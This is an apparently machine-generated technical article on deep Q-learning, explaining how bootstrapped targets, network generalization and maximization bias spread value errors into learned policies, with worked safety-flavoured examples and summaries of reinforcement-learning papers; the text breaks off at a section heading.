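# Deep Q-learning in safety-critical decisions: how bootstrapped targets carry value errors into learned policies

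## Q-learning, deep Q-networks and the bootstrapped target

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards instead of being told the right action. It tries actions, or learns from records of actions that others took, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, learns a value for every action in every situation. This value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that computes these values. Researchers at DeepMind introduced it to play Atari video games, and others have since used learned action values to judge whether an action is safe and to suggest treatments for hospital patients.

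In ordinary supervised learning, the correct labels exist before training begins. Q-learning instead builds its own training targets by adding an observed reward to its estimate of the rewards that will follow, so the targets change along with the network's weights, as Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) point out in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The estimate also assumes that the agent will next take whichever action the network rates highest. An error in the network can therefore enter a target twice, through the choice of that action and through the value assigned to it.

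### States, rewards and action values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a next state $s'$. The probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. Whether this holds depends partly on how the designer defines the state. A single frame of a video game does not show which way a ball is moving, so Mnih and colleagues stacked the last four frames to form the state. Some states are terminal, meaning that they end the episode.

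A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting. It gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. The return is the discounted total of the rewards that come after a given moment,

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10, because $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$. Discounting keeps infinite sums finite, and it also shrinks distant harm. A penalty of 100 that arrives twenty steps after the first reward counts for only about 12.

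The Q-function of a policy, $q_\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It is also called the action value. The same action can have different values under different policies. Pulling out to overtake, for example, has one value if a careful driver handles the next ten seconds and another if a reckless driver does.

A return is the first reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next step onwards. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

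$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\, q_\pi(s',a') \,\Big|\, s,a \Big]$$

The sum averages over the actions that $\pi$ might take in the next state. For the best possible policy there is no need to average, since that policy takes a best action, and the equation for the optimal values $q_*$ has a maximum in place of the sum:

$$q_*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} q_*(s',a') \,\Big|\, s,a \Big]$$

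An agent that knew $q_*$ could act optimally without a model of the world or planning, by taking the action with the highest value in each state. This is called the greedy policy. There may be several optimal policies, but they all have the same action values.

### The Q-learning update and the policy inside it

Q-learning does not know $q_*$ or the transition probabilities. It starts from arbitrary estimates $Q(s,a)$ and corrects them one experience at a time. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ with reward $r$, the update is

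$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \Big( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \Big)$$

The bootstrapped target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, is the observed reward plus the learner's own discounted estimate of future rewards. If $s'$ is terminal, the target is just $r$. The difference in the large brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. The Bellman error is the average TD error at a given state and action, taken over all possible rewards and next states. A value error is the difference between an estimate and the true value under the policy in question. Training can measure TD errors directly from data, but not value errors, because the true values are unknown.

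Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to $q_*$ with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state and action, it tries every action in every state infinitely often, and its learning rates shrink at a suitable pace (their sum is infinite, the sum of their squares finite). Almost any policy that meets the exploration condition can gather the experience. The guarantee depends on the table, because Watkins had already shown that the method may not converge correctly with other representations, which include neural networks. Watkins and Dayan also note that early in learning the estimates "may not accurately reflect the policy they implicitly define".

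A comparison with a related method, Expected Sarsa, makes that remark precise. Expected Sarsa takes a chosen policy $\pi$ and moves each estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\, Q(s',a')$$

which copies the Bellman equation for $\pi$ with estimates in place of true values. The policy in this sum is the target policy. When it stays fixed, the estimates converge (again in a table) to $q_\pi$. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, treat Q-learning as a special case of this method, and the step is short. Let $\pi$ be the greedy policy of the current estimates. It puts all its probability on the action with the highest $Q(s',a')$, or shares it among several actions that tie, and tied actions have equal values anyway. So the weighted sum equals $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, and Expected Sarsa has become Q-learning.

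At any moment in training, the Q-learning update moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the value of taking $a$ and then following the greedy policy of the current estimates. This target policy changes whenever an update changes which action has the highest estimated value. Under the conditions of the convergence theorem, the values and the policy settle together, because $q_*$ is the Q-function of its own greedy policy. Until then, or where those conditions fail, the target policy may be a poor one that is greedy only because of errors in the estimates.

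### Targets that use what actually happened

The behaviour policy, which collected the data, does not appear in the Q-learning target. It determines which transitions are in the data but not which next action is assumed in the target, so Q-learning is an off-policy method. According to Singh et al., such methods may update on "hypothetical actions", ones that the agent did not execute.

Plain Sarsa, by contrast, uses the target $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the next action recorded in the data. The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, the five items in the update. With a fixed behaviour policy, Sarsa estimates the value of that policy, including the effects of its mistakes.

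Q-learning and Sarsa learn different routes in a standard exercise where an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall, and it explores by picking a random action one time in ten. Q-learning finds the values of the shortest path, along the very edge, which is the best path for an agent that never makes a random move. Because the agent does make random moves while it learns, it sometimes falls. Sarsa's targets include those random moves, so it learns a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward during training. If the random moves gradually died out, both methods would end up on the short path. Neither method's estimates are wrong here, because the two methods evaluate different policies.

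Monte Carlo methods wait for the episode to end and use the actual return as the target instead of an estimate. This target contains no value error, but it reflects the behaviour policy, and randomness in every later step adds noise. Monte Carlo methods can also waste information. Suppose there are eight short episodes. One starts in state A, moves to state B with no reward, and ends with a reward of 0. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1 and the seventh with 0. B's average return is 0.75. The Monte Carlo estimate for A is 0, because the only episode that visited A returned 0. The bootstrapped estimate, without discounting, is 0.75, because A led to B and B's average comes from all eight episodes. If the process is Markov, 0.75 is the better prediction. This argument for bootstrapping depends on the estimate for B being based on real outcomes.

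### Deep Q-networks

A table is impractical for Atari, where the state is a stack of images. Mnih and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional network that takes four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and has one output unit for each available action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. A single pass through the network estimates the value of every action in a given state, including actions never tried there. An untried entry in a table keeps its initial value, but the network's estimate for an untried action depends on weights that training has fitted to other situations.

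Training reduces the average squared TD error. For a transition $(s,a,r,s')$ the loss is

$$\Big( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^{-}) - Q(s,a;\theta) \Big)^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\theta^{-}$ for an older copy of them. The algorithm alternates between acting and fitting. The agent acts by an ε-greedy rule: it takes a random action with probability ε and the highest-rated action otherwise. In the 2013 experiments ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed there. Each transition goes into a replay memory, which held the most recent million frames. After each step the program draws 32 stored transitions at random, computes a target for each and adjusts the weights a little to shrink the loss.

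Replay lets each experience contribute to many updates. Random draws break up the strong similarity between consecutive frames, which would otherwise make learning inefficient. The memory also mixes data from many past versions of the policy, so a sudden change in the favoured action does not replace all the training data at once. Because the stored transitions come from older policies, the designers needed an off-policy method. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance deteriorated severely when replay was switched off. With replay, the later version of the DQN they describe beat previous machine learning methods on 43 of 49 games.

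Replay has limits that matter for rare accidents. The 2013 replay memory sampled uniformly and overwrote its oldest frames, so one crash among a million frames was no more likely to be selected than any other frame and was eventually lost. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) sampled some transitions more often than others, and its agent outperformed uniform replay on 41 of 49 games. But no sampling scheme can add events that never occurred. Watkins and Dayan had already observed that an agent that replays old episodes indefinitely learns the best actions for its sample of the environment rather than for the environment itself.

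The older weights $\theta^{-}$ belong to the target network. The program periodically copies the current weights into this network, and keeping the targets fixed between copies steadies training. The 2013 algorithm had no separate target network and computed its targets from the current weights. Both versions treat the target as a constant when updating $\theta$, so the gradient runs only through the prediction $Q(s,a;\theta)$.

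The update ignores the target's gradient because the target is supposed to carry information backwards, from later events to earlier predictions. If the gradient also ran through the target, training could shrink the error by moving the later value towards the earlier prediction. Suppose a process starts in state A and moves with equal chance to B, which always pays 1, or to C, which always pays 0, with no discounting. The true values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. With these values, the squared TD error is 0.25 on the first step and zero on the second, an average of 0.125. Moving B to 0.75 and C to 0.25 makes every squared error 0.0625. Full gradient descent on the squared TD error would settle on those wrong values, even with a separate table entry for each state and unlimited data. Stopping the gradient at the target avoids this, but the update then no longer follows the slope of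 any one fixed loss, so the usual guarantee that gradient descent reduces the loss does not apply.

In the 2013 work, the team replaced every positive reward in training with 1 and every negative one with −1 so that they could use one learning rate for all games. They noted that an agent trained this way cannot distinguish between rewards of different sizes. This hardly matters in Pong, but in a task where a scratch scores −1 and a collision scores −100, it would erase the distinction the designer cares about most.

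### The junction

In a small example, a vehicle at junction J can take the long way or a shortcut. Neither move gives an immediate reward. The long way leads to a state with a guaranteed reward of 8, after which the episode ends. The shortcut leads to state B, where the vehicle can brake, for a reward of 5, or swerve, for a reward of −100. Either action ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

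The agent learns offline, from a fixed set of records with no further driving. The records contain both routes from J, and every driver who reached B braked. The network fits the recorded outcomes, so its values are 5 for braking and 8 for the end of the long way. The records contain no data on swerving, and the network's output for it happens to be +12.

The Q-learning target for the shortcut is 0 + 0.9 × max(5, 12) = 10.8, and the target for the long way is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Once the estimates at J match these targets, the greedy policy takes the shortcut to B and swerves there, because swerving has the higher estimate. Its return from J is 0.9 × (−100) = −90.

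| Target at J | Shortcut | Long way | Greedy choice at J | Return obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate at B (Q-learning) | 10.8 | 7.2 | Shortcut, then swerve | −90 |
| Logged action at B (Sarsa) | 4.5 | 7.2 | Long way | 7.2 |
| True optimal value | 4.5 | 7.2 | Long way | 7.2 |

The wrong value estimate for swerving in B caused all of this. It made swerving the assumed next action, and it was carried back to J, where it raised the estimate for the shortcut above that for the long way. The shortcut's estimate is 100.8 higher than the return the greedy policy actually obtains. Yet every TD error in the records is zero, because the estimates of 10.8, 7.2, 5 and 8 all match their targets. The one large Bellman error, −112, is at swerving in B, and it never enters the loss because the records contain no transition for that action. This is a gap in the records' coverage, meaning how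 well they include the states and actions that the policy would reach. A greedy policy whose choices are distorted by value errors in this way is a biased policy.

The target that uses the logged action gives the shortcut a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The Monte Carlo return gives the same value, since every recorded trip by that route ended in braking. With either method, the policy chooses the long way. Neither method corrects the estimate for swerving, which is still +12, so a vehicle that reached B for another reason, such as a closed road, would still swerve if it acted greedily.

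Using the logged action is not always better, either. Suppose that braking earns 10 instead, and that half the recorded drivers stalled at B and earned 0. The logged-action targets for the shortcut now average 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the agent takes the long way for 7.2, although a driver who took the shortcut and always braked would get 0.9 × 10 = 9. Q-learning is meant to find such improvements by combining the best recorded pieces of behaviour into a policy that nobody in the data followed. It would find this one if its estimate for swerving were not absurd.

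An agent that could keep driving would correct the original mistake quickly. Its first swerve would return −100, and with a learning rate of 0.5 a table entry of +12 would drop to −44. Braking would then rank first in B, the target for the shortcut would fall to 4.5, and the preference at J would soon reverse. But the agent has to crash to get this correction, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a road.

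### What a guarantee could mean

Anyone about to deploy such a policy will want a guarantee, but the word can mean different things. It may mean near-optimal return, where the policy's expected return is within some margin ε of the best achievable. It may mean bounded expected cost, where the designer scores harm separately from reward and the expected total harm stays under a budget. Or it may mean a bounded chance of failure, where the probability of ever entering a forbidden state during an episode is at most some δ. A high average score does not by itself establish any of these, and it is a particularly poor substitute for the last. Suppose one policy always earns 8, while another earns 9 on 999 trips in a thousand and crashes on the remaining one for −100. The second has the higher average, about 8.89, and would keep it until the designer set the crash penalty above 991. A hundred test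 drives of the second policy would pass without a crash about nine times in ten. A budget on expected cost can also fail to separate rare crashes from frequent minor harm, since a limit of 0.01 per trip allows either a scratch of cost 0.01 every time or a crash of cost 10 once in a thousand trips. Where a single failure is grave, the guarantee has to bound the probability of that failure directly, or at least assign it a cost that a slightly faster route could not outweigh.

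## How an error in one value spreads to others, and what longer targets change

At the junction, one wrong estimate raised the target for the step before it. On a longer route, this happens at every step, and the network adds a small error each time it fits a target imperfectly. A short calculation gives an upper bound on the sum of these errors.

### The error recursion

Let $e(k)$ be the largest error in any value estimate after $k$ rounds of updates, measured against the optimal values $q_*$. Suppose first that each round replaces every estimate with its exact expected Q-learning target. In any next state, the highest estimate exceeds the highest true value by at most $e(k)$, because no estimate is more than $e(k)$ too high. It falls short by at most $e(k)$, because the estimate for the best action is at most that much too low. The target multiplies this difference by $\gamma$, and the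 expected reward adds no error, so one round shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma e(k)$. This property is called a contraction in the maximum norm. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) surveys the analysis of Q-learning based on it.

A network does not land exactly on its targets. If it misses them by at most $\varepsilon$ in each round, then

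$$e(k+1) \le \gamma\, e(k) + \varepsilon$$

and applying this repeatedly gives

$$e(k) \le \gamma^k e(0) + \varepsilon\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1})$$

The first term shrinks to zero and the sum in brackets approaches $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the worst error eventually settles at no more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 1, a hundred times $\varepsilon$, and the starting error takes about 460 rounds to shrink to a hundredth of its size. How much return the greedy policy loses depends on whether the errors change which action ranks first.

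The limit of 1 is a worst case, in which every miss is in the same direction. Random misses partly cancel. For misses that average zero and have standard deviation $\sigma$, *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (Song, Park and Lee, 2026) bounds the typical error by $\sigma/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, assuming for simplicity that the update is linear. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the bound is about 0.07. In Q-learning, misses may cancel less than this, because the maximum in the target tends to select overestimates.

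Chen and Maguluri show that with a constant learning rate, sampling noise leaves an error floor proportional to that rate, so a shrinking learning rate removes it. But if the network cannot represent the true values, its errors have a fixed direction, and no learning rate averages them out.

### An error in a chain of five states

In this example, an agent passes through five states, A to E, in order before the episode ends. There are no rewards, so every true value is 0. The network cannot fit E, and its estimate for E stays at 1. Each sweep computes all the targets from the previous sweep's estimates, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The value errors then develop as follows.

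| After sweep | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |

After four sweeps, the estimates for A, B, C and D all match their targets, so their TD errors are zero, but all four estimates are wrong by nearly 1. A correction spreads no faster than the error did. If new data lowered the estimate for E to 0 in the fifth sweep, A would stay wrong until the ninth. A target network slows the spread of both errors and corrections, because the bootstrapped part of each target changes only when the program copies the weights.

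Small errors also accumulate along the same route. Suppose the network can fit E, but its estimate in every state is 0.01 above the target. The error at E is 0.01. At D it is $0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.0199$, and at C, B and A it is 0.0297, 0.0394 and 0.0490. In a chain of a hundred states, the estimate for the first state would be 0.63 too high.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind with deep Q-networks. Its "combination lock" task has between 256 and 4,096 states in a line. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. Rewards are not discounted, so an error does not shrink as it passes back to earlier states. One DQN used ordinary one-step targets. The other added up 64 recorded rewards before bootstrapping, which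 reduces the longest chain of bootstrapped updates from 4,096 to 64.

The two networks ended with similar TD errors, but the one-step network had much larger value errors, which grew with distance from the goal. Its success rate also fell sooner as the lock got longer. A bigger network, a lower learning rate and slower target updates helped little or not at all. Gaps in the data cannot explain these errors, since the records covered every state and action. However, the set-up suited the 64-step network, because each of its recorded windows held either 64 right actions or 64 wrong ones, so no mistake followed a right first action.

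### Leakage at a sharp edge

Networks are prone to large errors where the true value changes abruptly. Two points on either side of a wall or cliff edge have almost the same coordinates but may have very different values. A network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so it underestimates the difference. Bootstrapping then spreads the error to states far from the edge. Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) named this leakage propagation in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*.

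Their agent wandered at random through two-dimensional maps with walls and a few circular reward zones. A small network received only the agent's coordinates and learned the value of the random policy from 100 recorded walks, with $\gamma = 0.99$. For comparison, the team obtained nearly exact values by averaging 1,000 simulated walks from each point on a grid. One map had two sealed rooms with a reward in the lower room only, so every true value in the upper room was 0. Monte Carlo regression, which fits the network to the actual returns, overestimated values in a narrow strip along the wall. TD learning overestimated them across much of the upper room and also seemed to underestimate values on the rewarded side. Near a real hazard, high values spreading from the safe side could hide the danger, and low values spreading from the hazard could make safe states look dangerous.

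Bootstrapping and the network's generalization between states were enough to spread value errors in these experiments, which used no maximum in the target and evaluated the same policy that collected the data.

The same researchers worked out the effect exactly in a chain of states 0, 1, 2 and so on. From any state after 0 the process moves right with probability $p$ and left with probability $q = 1-p$, where $p$ is less than one half. From 0 it always moves to 1. All rewards are zero, so all true values are zero, but the network has to give state 0 the value $\alpha$, as if a wall stood there with high values behind it. At every other state, TD learning settles where the estimate equals its expected target:

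$$v_s = \gamma\,(p\, v_{s+1} + q\, v_{s-1})$$

The bounded solution is $v_s = \alpha r^s$, with

$$r = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 4pq\gamma^2}}{2p\gamma}$$

When $p = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, $r$ is about 0.73, and less than 5% of the error remains ten steps from the wall. With the same $p$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $r$ is about 0.956 and 64% remains. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the value of every state in the chain approaches $\alpha$. Monte Carlo regression would give every state except state 0 the correct value, because every observed return is 0.

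A result that Yann Ollivier published the same year explains why training does not remove the error. In processes like this one, which make each move as often as its reverse, TD learning descends the slope of

$$\gamma D + (1-\gamma) M$$

where $M$ is the average squared value error and $D$ is half the average squared difference between the errors of consecutive states. If all estimates are wrong by the same amount, $D$ is zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the quantity that matters, $M$, has a weight of only 0.01, so a nearly flat error costs very little.

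John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 1997 that the error of the TD solution is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that of the best available fit, and they noted a tighter factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, these factors are 100 and about 7, but neither can be used to predict when leakage will occur.

A better description of the state can prevent the blur. When Penedones and colleagues hand-coded a transformation that moved the two sides of each wall apart, the leakage disappeared. Features that a network learned from the recorded walks helped less. One kind, which predicted the agent's future positions, had to be trained on Monte Carlo targets because bootstrapping would have brought the leakage back.

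### Monte Carlo targets and the case for bootstrapping

Monte Carlo errors stay where they arise, but bootstrapping makes fuller use of the data, as the eight short episodes showed. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (Penedones, Riquelme and colleagues, 2019) shows how much this can reduce the variance of the estimates. In one example, ten actions lead from a start state to ten different states, and all ten routes then merge before a random final reward. About ten of every 100 episodes pass through each of the ten states, so Monte Carlo averages only about ten returns for each. TD learning updates all ten states toward the value of the state where the routes merge, which averages all 100 returns, so the variance is ten times smaller. With $k$ routes, it is $k$ times smaller.

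When the team then forced a fixed error on a state just before the merge, TD still did better with little data, but Monte Carlo did better with plenty. In their larger tests, Monte Carlo did better in most of the mazes once there were many recorded walks, but TD did well on four Atari games at every data size they tried.

The λ-return is a weighted average of the targets that bootstrap after one step, two steps, three steps and so on, with weights $(1-\lambda)$, $(1-\lambda)\lambda$, $(1-\lambda)\lambda^2$ and so on. It ranges from the one-step target at $\lambda = 0$ to the Monte Carlo return at $\lambda = 1$. The limit on the worst error falls from $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ with the one-step target to $\varepsilon(1-\gamma\lambda)/(1-\gamma)$ with the λ-return. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, the multiplier on $\varepsilon$ drops from 100 to about 11, provided that the noisier target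 does not make $\varepsilon$ larger.

No single $\lambda$ suits every problem. In the 2019 experiments, $\lambda = 0.75$ was a good choice in the mazes but the worst of the values tried on Atari. Penedones and colleagues therefore chose the target state by state. They used three networks trained on Monte Carlo returns to estimate a 95% interval for each value. Training used the bootstrapped target if it fell inside the interval and the middle of the interval otherwise. This method usually performed close to the better of TD and Monte Carlo, although on Atari the intervals may have been so wide that the method was nearly plain TD.

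The same choice has come up in language models. There, the state is the prompt and the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward arrives when the answer is complete. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward from each point in the text. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematical problems that it could already solve. A sound training method should reach a nearly perfect score on such an easy set, so if training fails, the method is probably at fault.

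Training was unstable with $\lambda = 0.99$ in the critic's target, which consisted largely of the critic's own earlier predictions. A thousand tokens before the end of an answer, the weight on the final reward is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. The critic's explained variance, the share of the variation in the target that its predictions account for, quickly approached 1, but the critic could match such a target closely and still be wrong about which answers would succeed.

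Qi and colleagues then trained the critic on the final reward alone, a Monte Carlo target, and kept $\lambda = 0.99$ for the updates to the language model. Training became steadier and faster. For the model's updates, they later preferred a $\lambda$ that varies with the length of the answer, so that the final reward's weight at the first token stays near 8%. Only the small test provides evidence for the Monte Carlo target, because in the larger comparisons that followed, the critic they compared against used Monte Carlo targets too.

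### Windows of recorded actions

The language model generated its own training answers, so their final rewards reflected its own behaviour. A learner that works from old records does not have this advantage. It can still bootstrap less often with an n-step target, which adds up $n$ recorded rewards first:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_n + \gamma^n \max_{a} Q(s_n, a)$$

With an $n$-step target, an error in the last estimate is multiplied by $\gamma^n$ before it enters the target, and the bound on the worst error becomes $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^n)$. For $n = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier on $\varepsilon$ is about 20 instead of 100. In the five-state chain, a five-step target for A would not use E's estimate.

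Longer targets have two drawbacks. They are noisier because they include more random rewards and transitions. They also depend on the recorded behaviour, since an n-step target gives the value of taking the first action, copying that behaviour for the rest of the window and acting greedily only after that. If the recorded behaviour was poor, good actions get low values, as with the drivers who stalled at B. If it was more careful than the new policy will be, the values can be too high for the new policy.

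Importance sampling can in principle correct the mismatch. It weights each window by how much more likely its actions are under the target policy than under the behaviour policy. But if the recorded driver took the greedy action half the time, only one five-step window in sixteen would contain four greedy actions after the first. That window would get a weight of 16, and the other fifteen would get 0. Estimates from so few windows vary a great deal. Capping the weights reduces the variance but reintroduces bias, as Li, Park and Levine (2025) point out in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*.

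Many researchers leave the mismatch uncorrected, which can work well with enough data. Park and colleagues trained simulated robots on up to a billion recorded transitions, a thousand times the usual amount. Their one-step method, SAC+BC, learns a policy that seeks high estimated values while staying close to the recorded actions. In two of their tasks, a robot arm presses buttons to solve a "Lights Out" puzzle. The table gives success rates in percent for SAC+BC with one-step and 25-step targets.

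| Recorded transitions | 20 buttons, one-step | 20 buttons, 25-step | 24 buttons, one-step | 24 buttons, 25-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 17 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 million | 19 | 40 | 14 | 16 |
| 100 million | 19 | 71 | 14 | 21 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 71 | 16 | 36 |

More data barely improved the one-step method. The 25-step targets did worse than the one-step method with a million transitions and much better with a billion, as expected of a noisier target. However, the team tuned both methods on the largest dataset, which may have hurt their results on the small ones. On the billion-transition data for a humanoid walking through a maze, longer targets raised the success rate after a million training steps from 5% to 82%. Both methods scored 0 on a task that involved arranging eight cubes.

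The researchers chose tasks whose records covered what a good policy needs, and the one-step method could solve easier versions with fewer objects. Networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, did not close the performance gap. The length of the bootstrapping chain is therefore a plausible cause, but part of the difficulty lies in the policy, which has to learn a complicated rule for reaching distant goals.

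The paper's method, SHARSA, addresses both problems. One policy proposes subgoals 25 or 50 steps ahead, another acts to reach them, and the values come from Sarsa targets. It reached 96% and 71% on the two puzzles and 21% with the eight cubes. But it relies on the recorded behaviour being nearly optimal within each short window.

### Action chunks

An action-chunk critic also removes the mismatch, by estimating the value of a sequence of $h$ actions instead of a single one. Its target adds up the rewards from the recorded sequence and bootstraps from the best next sequence. The multiplier is again $1/(1-\gamma^h)$, about 20 for $h = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. Because the critic evaluates the whole recorded sequence, a poor action later in it no longer lowers the estimated value of a good first action.

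A policy that acts in chunks reacts more slowly, because it commits to all $h$ actions and ignores whatever it observes along the way. Another, less obvious problem arises when the people in the records did react to what they saw.

Suppose drivers at a blind corner creep forward and look. Nine times in ten the road is clear, and they accelerate for a reward of 10. The rest of the time a pedestrian is crossing, and the drivers brake for a reward of 5. In the records, "creep, then accelerate" always earns 10, because drivers did it only when the road was clear, so a chunk critic learns a value of 10 for it. A vehicle that carried out the chunk without looking would hit a pedestrian one time in ten. With a reward of −100 per collision, it would average −1. Always braking would earn 5, and looking first would average 9.5.

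Li and colleagues measure this problem by comparing the states in the records with those that would follow if the same actions ran blind. If the two distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon_h$ for every recorded chunk (in total variation distance, the largest gap in the probability of any event), and the records include the chunks an optimal policy would produce, then the chunked policy falls short of the optimum by at most

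$$\frac{3\,\varepsilon_h}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^h)}$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. If the difference is small only on average across chunks, the policy can be very poor, because a rare lucky sequence may get the highest value. At the blind corner the difference is 0.1 for the accelerating chunk and 0.9 for the braking one, so the bound offers no comfort there.

They also compare chunks with n-step targets of the same length. Their result favours chunks when, at every recorded state and action, following the records through the window loses more than $3\varepsilon_h/(1-\gamma)$ compared with acting optimally. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_h = 0.001$, that threshold is 0.3. The comparison is somewhat biased towards chunks because it uses the n-step learner's own estimate of its value, which may be lower than what its policy actually earns.

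One remedy is to evaluate long chunks of actions but carry out only the first action or two before observing again. At the blind corner, the vehicle would creep forward, see the pedestrian and choose again. Li and colleagues' method uses this approach, and it beat the alternatives they tested on six hard simulated robot tasks.

In Chunk-Guided Q-Learning, Song and colleagues train an ordinary one-step critic alongside a chunk critic, which serves only as a guide. The one-step critic minimises its usual TD loss plus $\beta$ times a penalty for differing from the chunk critic. The penalty is heavier when the one-step estimate is the lower of the two. The final policy chooses one action at a time, so it can still react to each new state.

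Their analysis of the guide uses a simplified model, in which noise in the targets contributes at most $\sigma^2/\big((1+\beta)^2-\gamma^2\big)$ to the expected squared error. For $\gamma = 0.99$, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.01 lowers this limit from about $50\sigma^2$ to $25\sigma^2$. It also adds a quarter of the chunk critic's own squared error to the overall error bound, plus a term for the interaction between the two sources of error. A larger $\beta$ suppresses more noise but brings in more of the chunk critic's error, and the choice of $\beta$ mattered a great deal in the experiments.

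The team compared methods on offline robot tasks, and the table shows their success rates in percent. Each result comes from 150 test episodes, and the team ran training four times for each of its own entries. The one-step, n-step and chunked columns are versions of the same underlying algorithm.

| Tasks | One-step | n-step | Chunked | Chunk-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving two cubes | 29 | 11 | 39 | 69 |
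| Moving three cubes | 10 | 23 | 83 | 94 |
| Moving four cubes | 17 | 36 | 45 | 82 |
| Average of six manipulation groups | 38 | 35 | 57 | 76 |
| Average of three navigation groups | 49 | 24 | 8 | 35 |

Chunk guidance had the best average on manipulation tasks, although another chunk-based method, DEAS, did better in two of the six groups. The n-step targets did not improve results on average, unlike in Park's experiments on much larger datasets. On navigation tasks, where simulated ants and humanoids walk through mazes, guidance made the one-step method worse. Song and colleagues think that chunked policies are hard to learn for walking, which needs quick reactions, and that the poor chunk critic passed its errors to the one-step critic.

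## Overestimation from choosing the highest estimate

The Q-learning target uses the highest estimate for the next state. The highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, even if each estimate is right on average. Researchers call this maximization bias.

### The expected maximum

Let $q(a)$ be the true value of action $a$ in some state, and let each estimate $Q(a)$ equal $q(a)$ plus noise that averages zero. Call the truly best action $a^*$. Whatever the noise does, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for $a^*$. Taking expectations gives

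$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a Q(a)\Big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[Q(a^*)\big] = q(a^*) = \max_a q(a)$$

The highest estimate equals the true value of $a^*$ on average only if the estimate for $a^*$ always ranks first or ties for first. If noise sometimes lifts another action's estimate above it, the highest estimate is too high on average. The proof does not require the errors to be independent or to follow any particular distribution. With the signs reversed, the same proof shows that the lowest of several noisy cost estimates is too low on average.

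For two actions that are both worth 0, with independent standard normal errors $X$ and $Y$, the size of the bias is easy to work out. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them:

$$\max(X,Y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(X+Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}|X-Y|$$

Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and their estimates $X$ and $Y$ are independent standard normal variables. The higher estimate equals $(X+Y)/2 + |X-Y|/2$. The first term averages 0. The difference $X-Y$ is normal with variance 2, so its absolute value averages $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, and the expected maximum is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56. With 18 equal actions, the size of the full Atari action set, the expected maximum is about 1.82.

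### Repeated backups

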